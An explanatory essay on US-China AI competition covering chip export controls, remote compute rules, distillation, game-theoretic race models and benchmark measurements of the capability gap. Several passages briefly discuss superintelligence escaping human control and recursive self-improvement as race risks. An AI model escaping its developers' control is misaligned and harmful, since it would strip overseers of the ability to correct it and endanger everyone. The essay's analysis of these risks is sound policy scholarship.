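# Whether advanced AI can be contained within national borders, and how far AI competition is a race between national blocs

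## What it would mean to contain AI, and what would make it a race

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models, and the US and Chinese governments regard the technology as a source of economic and military strength. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China on national security grounds. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying on 13 September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins".

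US policy is based on the ideas that a country can keep advanced AI and its benefits at home and that countries are racing for it. Either idea could be true without the other.

A country can keep an AI model's weights and training methods secret while people abroad still use the model. Rivals can also hire its researchers, or train their own models on its outputs until they come close to matching it. Whether the country has contained its AI depends on which of these it wants to prevent. Two blocs developing AI are in a race only when both want something that only one can have, and each speeds up in response to the other.

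Governments may race for a technology even if it will leak within months, because each fears what the other could do in those months. But the faster a lead disappears, the less a government gains by being first, so whether AI can be contained affects how far AI competition is a race.

### How developers train, run and copy a model

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. In training, the developer passes very large amounts of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when the output is wrong. The resulting skills are stored in the weights rather than programmed by hand, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed,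 puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The money pays for data, specialised staff and compute, the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips.

Running a model means loading its weights onto chips and sending it requests. One answer uses little compute, but serving millions of users takes a lot, and reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, use more per answer. According to the same assessment, recent progress has come increasingly from extra compute at the time of use and from further training after the main run. A shortage of chips therefore limits what a finished model can do and how many people it can serve, as well as how good the next model will be.

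OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers and let customers send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead, and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter them. This greatly helps researchers and firms with small budgets, but nobody can recall the weights after release, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than from a model on the developer's own servers.

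A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a capable model many requests and trains another model on the answers. Firms routinely do this with their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions. The Straits Times reports that the United States accuses half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of distilling models without permission on an "industrial scale", and that China's government calls the accusations unfounded.

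### The layers that could cross a border

A government that wants to contain AI has to decide which layer to contain: chips, compute, model weights, access to a running model, know-how and people, or the economic gains. The choice matters because a customs officer can stop a crate of chips, but not a chatbot's answer or what an engineer remembers.

Containment is easiest to picture for chips. It would mean that developers in the restricted country cannot get enough controlled chips to train or serve frontier models, whether by purchase, by smuggling or through a third country. A few hundred smuggled chips would not mean containment had failed. But even a perfectly tight border would not contain the capability if the country's own factories made chips as good as the American ones.

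The legal tool for containing AI is the export control, a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technology go to certain countries or persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these rules. BIS imposed its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and reinforced them a year later, aiming to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. By the autumn of 2026, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters of advanced AI chips needed a licence for about 40 countries. They also needed one anywhere in the world if the customer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

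Remote access lets companies use chips in another country without importing them. A Chinese company can rent processing power in a Malaysian data centre, for example, and receive only the results. BIS long advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese firms could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already forbade this. Containing compute would mean preventing the barred firms from owning or renting it on a scale that matters.

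"A scale that matters" needs a number. Analysts often add up different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute of a single Nvidia H100. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), a rating of a chip's computing power. Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from the barred countries more than 12 million TPP, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An H100 is rated at roughly 15,800 TPP, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. WilmerHale calls that notably low, and it is a small fraction of what a developer uses to train a frontier model.

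A model's weights are a file, and containing them means keeping that file with the developer and the hosts it trusts. A single theft can permanently end containment, as can the developer's decision to publish the weights. Governments have done less to control weights than to control chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme, included an export control on model weights. The Trump administration never enforced the scheme, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

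A developer can keep its model's weights secure and still sell access abroad. At the access layer, containment means that the developer or its government decides who abroad may use the model and can enforce that decision. The US government used this power in June 2026 when it blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, reports that reaction abroad centred on Washington's control of a "kill switch". Controlling access still does not fully contain a model's capabilities, because any answer it gives could be used to train another model through distillation.

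Know-how includes the methods that developers publish, the methods they keep secret, and the habits that staff carry from job to job. To contain it, a country would have to keep its researchers and their unpublished methods at home. US law provides some of this control through the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's country. China has also told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

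The other layers exist to produce economic gains, which can cross borders even when those layers do not. If a German law firm subscribes to an American model, the fee goes to the United States, but the hours its lawyers save stay in Germany. So do any fall in their clients' bills and perhaps the loss of some junior jobs. Containing the gains would mean that users abroad benefit little, or pay most of what they gain to the provider.

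A single model can test containment at several layers. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models, a White House official accused the company of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. The US government has also accused Moonshot of distilling American models. If all of this were true, the chip rules, the limits on compute and American firms' terms of access would all have failed, even though the weights of the American models never left the firms' servers. China's government disputes the allegations.

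### When competition becomes a race

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." He doubts that the contest between the United States and China meets even that minimum, and sees the real race as one among mostly American companies. His requirement has three parts, all of which the two drivers met.

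A race needs a common goal, and in AI the usual candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, or the superintelligence that might follow it. If one country pursues AGI while the other mainly wants cheaper factories, both can get what they want. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, had already denied that a race to AGI was under way. Because the papers share two authors, their judgements are not independent.

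There was also only one space, so the second driver got nothing. In a race, whoever arrives first must win something that a rival arriving a few months later does not. The largest prize anyone has proposed is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. Some writers think the first state with superintelligence could gain one, perhaps by using it to find an enemy's missile submarines or build a missile defence without gaps. Rendall and colleagues also report doubts about this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, which is a claim about whether AI can be contained.

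Finally, in a race, each side speeds up because of the other. Two countries that both build faster because chips have become cheaper are not racing, even if they speed up at similar rates. The test is whether a change in one side's pace would change the other's. This is hard to observe because neither side has yet stopped for long enough to show how the other would respond.

Belief in the prize may be enough to start a race. International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and prompt it to respond. American officials believe in the prize, or at least say they do. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. In November 2025 Trump signed an order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), that describes America as "in a race for global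 technology dominance". Such statements are good evidence of how Washington sees the contest, but weak evidence of what Beijing is doing.

Ordinary competition between firms usually lacks the exclusive prize of a race. The second bakery to open on a street can still sell bread, and a company may well pay for two AI models. Firms can race, for a patent for instance, but they usually divide a market. An arms race differs from a race in having no finish line. States build up weapons because their rivals do, so each side's pace depends on the other's, and the build-up can go on for decades. American politicians use "race" and "arms race" interchangeably. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence".

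AI also differs from weapons such as planes and missiles, which states can count. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot easily be counted, so two sides could go to war each believing that it had a good chance of winning. They add that people could lose control of the systems they build, a danger that older arms races did not pose and one that would leave neither side the winner.

### The main actors, and the dates

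Neither the US nor the Chinese government is a single actor. BIS, the US export control agency, described its November 2026 rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the US government was divided over whether to issue the rule. In China, the State Council, the country's cabinet, set the national direction in 2017 with a plan to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

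The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI and Alibaba. These companies' interests do not always match their governments' wishes. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for pacing, a deliberate slowing of frontier development. Trump dismissed his warnings as "a hoax", and the authorities in Beijing called them "fearmongering".

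Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips on which American developers train their models, and it would like to sell to China too. It designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with US export limits, and in December 2025 Trump announced that it could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reports that Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in November 2026, a week after a House committee had called him to a closed briefing on national security concerns.

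The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's chips, mostly in Taiwan, so the leading "American" chip is a foreign product. American export controls can still cover it under the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain goods made abroad with American technology. BIS extended that rule in December 2024 with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). The same month, it added 140 entities to the Entity List, its register of organisations subject to special licence requirements, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

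Countries that host data centres matter because others can rent compute there. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, far above what their economies' size would suggest. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send such chips to these four countries and to Brazil, with exceptions for American-owned recipients (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Many such governments want AI sovereignty, the ability to build, run or govern the AI they depend on without another state's permission. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance finds that few of them seek complete self-sufficiency, which most observers consider unfeasible. They want assured access to foreign models and something of their own to fall back on.

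US government documents from after 29 September 2026 use "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence". Trump ordered the change that day, and MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* notes that the new term covers the same technologies as the old legal definition. The "super intelligence (SI) chips" in the BIS (2026) release announcing its November rule are therefore ordinary AI chips. Researchers such as Rendall and colleagues, however, use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human.

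On the same day, a group of technology executives signed a separate accord with the White House, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Three days earlier, the American and Chinese governments had announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

| Date | Event | Source |
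|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China publishes its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | State Council |
| 7 October 2022 | US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China | BIS |
| 17 October 2023 | US reinforces the 2022 chip controls | BIS |
| 2 December 2024 | US tightens controls on chip-making and lists 140 more entities | Kelley Drye |
| 15 January 2025 | Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | WilmerHale |
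| April 2025 | US requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 to China, then relents in July | Nvidia |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | The Legal 500 |
| July 2025 | US publishes an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
| November 2025 | Trump's order on the Genesis Mission speaks of a race for dominance in AI | Ballotpedia |
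| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers | Trump |
| June 2026 | US government blocks access to Anthropic's Fable model | Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive calls for pacing | Amodei |
| 26 September 2026 | US and China announce a channel for AI incidents | CBS News |
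| 29 September 2026 | Trump renames AI "super intelligence"; technology executives sign an accord | Compton |
| 19 November 2026 | US rule on remote access takes effect and rescinds the Diffusion Rule | Holland & Knight |

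## What models of a technology race predict

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces economists' models of technology races to studies, from 1979 onwards, of firms competing for a patent that only one of them can hold. Models of an AI race add the possibility that haste causes a disaster, which harms the losers as well as the winner.

### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later studies still use as a starting point. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless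 of the losing teams' precautions.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, is the loss a team suffers when a rival wins. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its chance of success is then about *s* − Δ, and so is the value to it of winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *s* is the leader's chance of success, *e* is the enmity between the teams, and 1 − *e* is the value of a rival's success. The follower therefore does better by overtaking when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or when *s* is greater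 than Δ/*e*. The leader can keep its safety as high as Δ/*e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake, and if its lead is larger than the enmity, it can be completely safe.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the follower could win with a safety of about 0.4, which would give it an expected payoff of about 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying behind. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20 per cent. Halving the enmity instead would have the same effect.

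The formula fits Dario Amodei's claim that a lead gives room to slow down. It also shows how a government could lose the extra room from a larger lead by making its rival more hostile. If a chip control widens a country's lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raises enmity on both sides from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4.

The model also does not show that racing for a lead makes anyone safer, because teams receive their capabilities at random and cannot invest in more. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) criticises it for leaving out the incentives to invest. If both sides spent heavily and gained equally, the gap between them would not change.

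### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

In the full model, each team's capability falls at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners on safety, so every team takes more care. Surprisingly, more information can make disaster more likely. With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67 per cent if every team knows all of them.

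A team that doesn't know where it stands in the race weighs a slightly better chance of winning against the danger of winning with a less safe AI, and chooses a moderate level of safety. If the teams can see each other's progress, the follower knows exactly how much safety it must give up to get ahead, so a leader with a narrow lead has to cut its own precautions to stay in front. A leader with a wide lead can take more care, but narrow leads are more common. The risk rises with the number of teams, and with five the chance of disaster is 80 per cent when they don't know their positions and 83 per cent when they do.

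However, Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own. With two teams, and with enmity and μ (how much skill counts) both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if teams know each other's capabilities and 78 per cent if each knows only its own.

In some models, teams choose only once how far to cut corners, and knowing a rival's capability helps them judge this precisely. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), developers can adjust their speed as they go, and information about a rival's conduct helps prevent a race because the others can respond to it. If there is any delay before rivals discover a developer's progress, a race by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Pacing, in which developers hold back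 their speed, can also be an equilibrium, because a developer that secretly speeds up can expect its rivals to find out and start racing. An outside evaluator working inside the company shortens the delay, so pacing holds in a wider range of cases.

Experimental evidence suggests that people also respond to their rivals' conduct. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe moves over several rounds, and unsafe moves raised their own risk of a setback. They were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had. Being ahead tended to make them more careful, as in Armstrong's formula, while falling behind kept them taking risks. These patterns explained their choices better than the maximum risk or their general taste for risk. But the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an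 AI disaster could hurt everyone.

### Three games, and the beliefs that produce them

Writers on AI often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built than if both did. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to build if the other builds. The name comes from a story of two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt their partner.

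*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, shows that the same race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a different game. In its model, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, both get 0. If one does, the superintelligence escapes control with probability *p* and everyone suffers the disaster. Otherwise, the builder wins and the other side loses as much as the builder gains. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

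Building alone is worthwhile only if the expected gain from winning exceeds the expected loss from disaster. The two are equal when the probability of disaster, *p*, is *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the gain from winning and *D* is the loss from disaster. If the loss is nine times the gain, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when *p* reaches 10 per cent. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the change happens at 1 per cent.

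When winning brings no lasting advantage, the side that comes second soon gets most of the benefit too. Abraham and colleagues allow for this by giving the second country a positive payoff, because it can adopt what the first has built. The table shows one side's expected payoffs in the three games, with winning worth 1 and disaster −9.

| Game | Chance of disaster | Value of coming second | Build alone | Neither builds | Both build | Only the rival builds |
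|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5% | −1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 |
| Stag hunt | 20% | −1 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.60 |
| No lasting prize | 5% | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

In the last row, both sides build and are better off than if neither had, so there is competition but no dilemma. Beliefs about the prize matter even when the risk is high enough for a stag hunt, because they determine how much the two sides must trust each other to hold back. In the stag hunt above, holding back makes sense for a side that thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. If coming second were worth 0.8, 7 per cent would be enough. Rapid copying makes it harder for a government to keep its lead, but it also reduces what that government would lose by stopping.

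Fear of losing to a rival makes restraint harder. If a government thinks losing is as bad as disaster, it needs to be 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it will do the same. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, warns that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. Some people in the Cold War took a similar view when they said "better dead than Red".

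One reader of the post on the prisoner's dilemma objected that a leader might value winning more highly than the post assumes, for example if superintelligence could save him from ageing and death. If the gain from winning were larger than the loss from disaster, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma until *p* was above 50 per cent. The two governments may also disagree about *p*. A government that puts the risk at 5 per cent will build anyway, and a more worried rival that knows this will build as well.

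Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result with a different choice, in which two countries decide at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks, both tend to accelerate. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The game is limited as a guide to agreements because it assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, so neither can choose a world without it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding shared risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

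### Whether the first to arrive could keep its lead

The writer Dan Wang, quoted by Sam Roggeveen in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, says Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Wang accepts that AI matters but doubts that the advantage would last, because Chinese developers follow American ones closely and would probably reach superintelligence soon after them. He compares this to the Soviet Union following the United States in building the atomic bomb.

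Roggeveen replies that this example can support either side. The Second World War would have turned out differently if Nazi Germany had built the bomb first, but being the second or third country to build it mattered much less during the Cold War. A short lead matters most to countries that are already fighting for survival.

Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat both a disarming strike and a missile shield. He explains why in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a set of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

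A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. A missile shield would face decoys and missiles that change course at random, and an enemy could smuggle a bomb into a city instead. Economic growth would not overcome nuclear deterrence either. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

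This is a strong argument that AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another, but it applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that the first army to use advanced AI might seize territory of marginal importance to a nuclear rival, and that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues add that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. RAND researcher Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a war could still start if they wrongly believe a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage.

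Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, could make even a short lead valuable. On the threshold view, an AI that becomes good enough at AI research could turn into a superintelligence within weeks or even hours. On the gradual view, each generation helps build the next, but rivals can steal or reproduce the gains.

The forecasters William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal about five years of progress at the old rate. But a rival that reached the same threshold six months later would speed up too. The leader would have a decisive advantage only if it could use those six months to disable its rival or keep the rival from reaching the threshold.

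Keeping the gains secret would be difficult. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in another Perry World House paper, cites an assessment by RAND experts that frontier companies are years away from protecting their models against sophisticated state hackers. He expects other countries to follow closely behind the United States, limited mainly by their computing power for adapting and running AI. A country that stole a model but had far fewer chips could run fewer copies of it, so a lead in compute might outlast a lead in models. Fearon adds that even brilliant designs need factories, production lines and trained soldiers, which take time to organise.

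### Sabotage, the Manhattan Trap and the case for speed

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat sole control of superintelligence as a real prize and propose to deter states from seeking it. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly, for example with cyberattacks, and if that failed, by attacking its data centres. States would expect this response and so would not make the attempt.

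There may be no form of sabotage that is both believable as a threat and effective. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would stop a rival's programme. Missiles could destroy a data centre, but the researchers find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They accept that a government might take the risk if it saw the other side's AI rapidly improving itself.

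Mueller adds that covert attacks are hard to trace, which weakens any threat to punish them, and that a country cannot protect every laboratory, power line and researcher. He also suggests that China might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first and then steal the results, which would mean espionage rather than mutual sabotage.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the case for racing to build superintelligence also give states reason not to race. Advocates of racing usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions hold, a state that sees its rival about to win has reason to attack before that happens. Racing also makes the developer more likely to lose control of what it builds. If the race succeeds, whoever controls the superintelligence could overpower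 the checks in their own democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, so each should prefer an agreement it can trust.

Their conclusion holds only if both governments fear disaster enough. On the payoffs in the table, a government that puts the risk of disaster at 5 per cent still prefers to build, even if it believes in the prize. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays urged the United States to race, believed in the prize and thought a healthy American lead would leave time to make the technology safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed the United States could get there without provoking China to attack first.

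The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, unusually, that a faster transition to AGI would shorten the most dangerous time, the long period before AGI when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She also thinks an AGI could help opponents avoid misreading each other by simulating the consequences of a blockade or a sanction. Her argument depends on governments being able to see at least each other's test results and computing power. She acknowledges that a state could lose out by disclosing more than its rival, and a race gives each side more reason to hide its progress.

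Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, and he has some evidence. By 2025, outside testing often lasted only days or weeks, whereas two years earlier AI companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also all allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did so. But his evidence concerns rival companies, mostly American, so we can infer little from it about how one government would respond to another.

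Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. This would avoid the intrusive inspections needed to limit AI itself, but the states with the most to gain from hiding their military systems would have to join. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States prepare for any outcome by making its AI industry more resilient and learning to counter its adversaries' AI weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

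### What the models cannot settle

In all three games in the table, both sides may end up building as fast as they can. In a prisoner's dilemma, this happens because neither side can do better by slowing down alone; in a stag hunt, because they do not trust each other; and in a contest with no lasting prize, because both benefit. Heavy spending in the United States and China is therefore consistent with any of these games. If one side credibly stopped, the other would want to stop as well only in a stag hunt.

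*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also distinguishes the incentive to beat rivals from developers' impatience and their disregard for risks to others. A developer with no rivals could still be impatient.

The models also simplify who is competing. Abraham and colleagues assume that each country directs its companies and that both countries see the same risks and benefits. If American companies mainly fear one another, an agreement between governments would have to change the companies' incentives too.

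Researchers have to estimate a race model's inputs from outside evidence. They can test how far apart two countries' AI systems are and time how quickly one catches up with the other. Enmity and the perceived chance of disaster are harder to measure, and the best evidence for them is what governments write, spend and do when a rival acts.

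## How far apart American and Chinese models are in tests

In theoretical models of a race, a leader with a wide lead can be more careful, so the size of the American lead matters to anyone who proposes slowing down. Analysts usually express it as a capability lag, the time between one country's model reaching a level of performance and another's matching it. They take the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests and find when an American model first scored as high.

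### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first American model to score that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 153.5 five months earlier, on 18 November 2025.

Measuring the gap in points gives a different answer. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, almost 8 points more. The best American models have gained about 15 points a year, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes about 6.5 months. Epoch AI puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, which would make the lag nearly seven months. The two methods give different lags because the top score rises in steps, as companies release new models, while converting points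 into months assumes steady growth.

These figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, which is the time a Chinese developer will need to match today's best American model. The two gaps are equal only if both sides keep improving at the same rate.

The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. A statistical model estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each benchmark (a standard set of tasks) by finding the values that best predict all the known results. Unlike in a simple average, doing well on a benchmark counts for more if most systems do badly on it.

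Percentages are much harder to interpret than months. Kimi K2.6's score was only 5 per cent below that of GPT-5.5 Pro, but that was a lag of five or six months. Other reported gaps are similarly small. The best American model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) put the gap at 6 per cent in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent in October.

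### What the testers found

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the two comparisons largely measure the same thing. At the usual rate of progress, though, gaining 8 points would take more than six months.

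CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It found that the model performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

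The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On one public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance.

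CAISI has an interest in the outcome of these comparisons. According to NIST, its parent institute, Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition. But its results do not always favour American companies. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the Chinese model level with GPT-5.2 (six months older) in overall ability and with Claude Opus 4.6 (only four months older) in hacking. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, well below Opus 4.8's 61 and no better than V4 Pro.

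The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached a similar figure for hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.

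The testers also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, while V4 Pro fell short of a weaker American model of about the same age. UK AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

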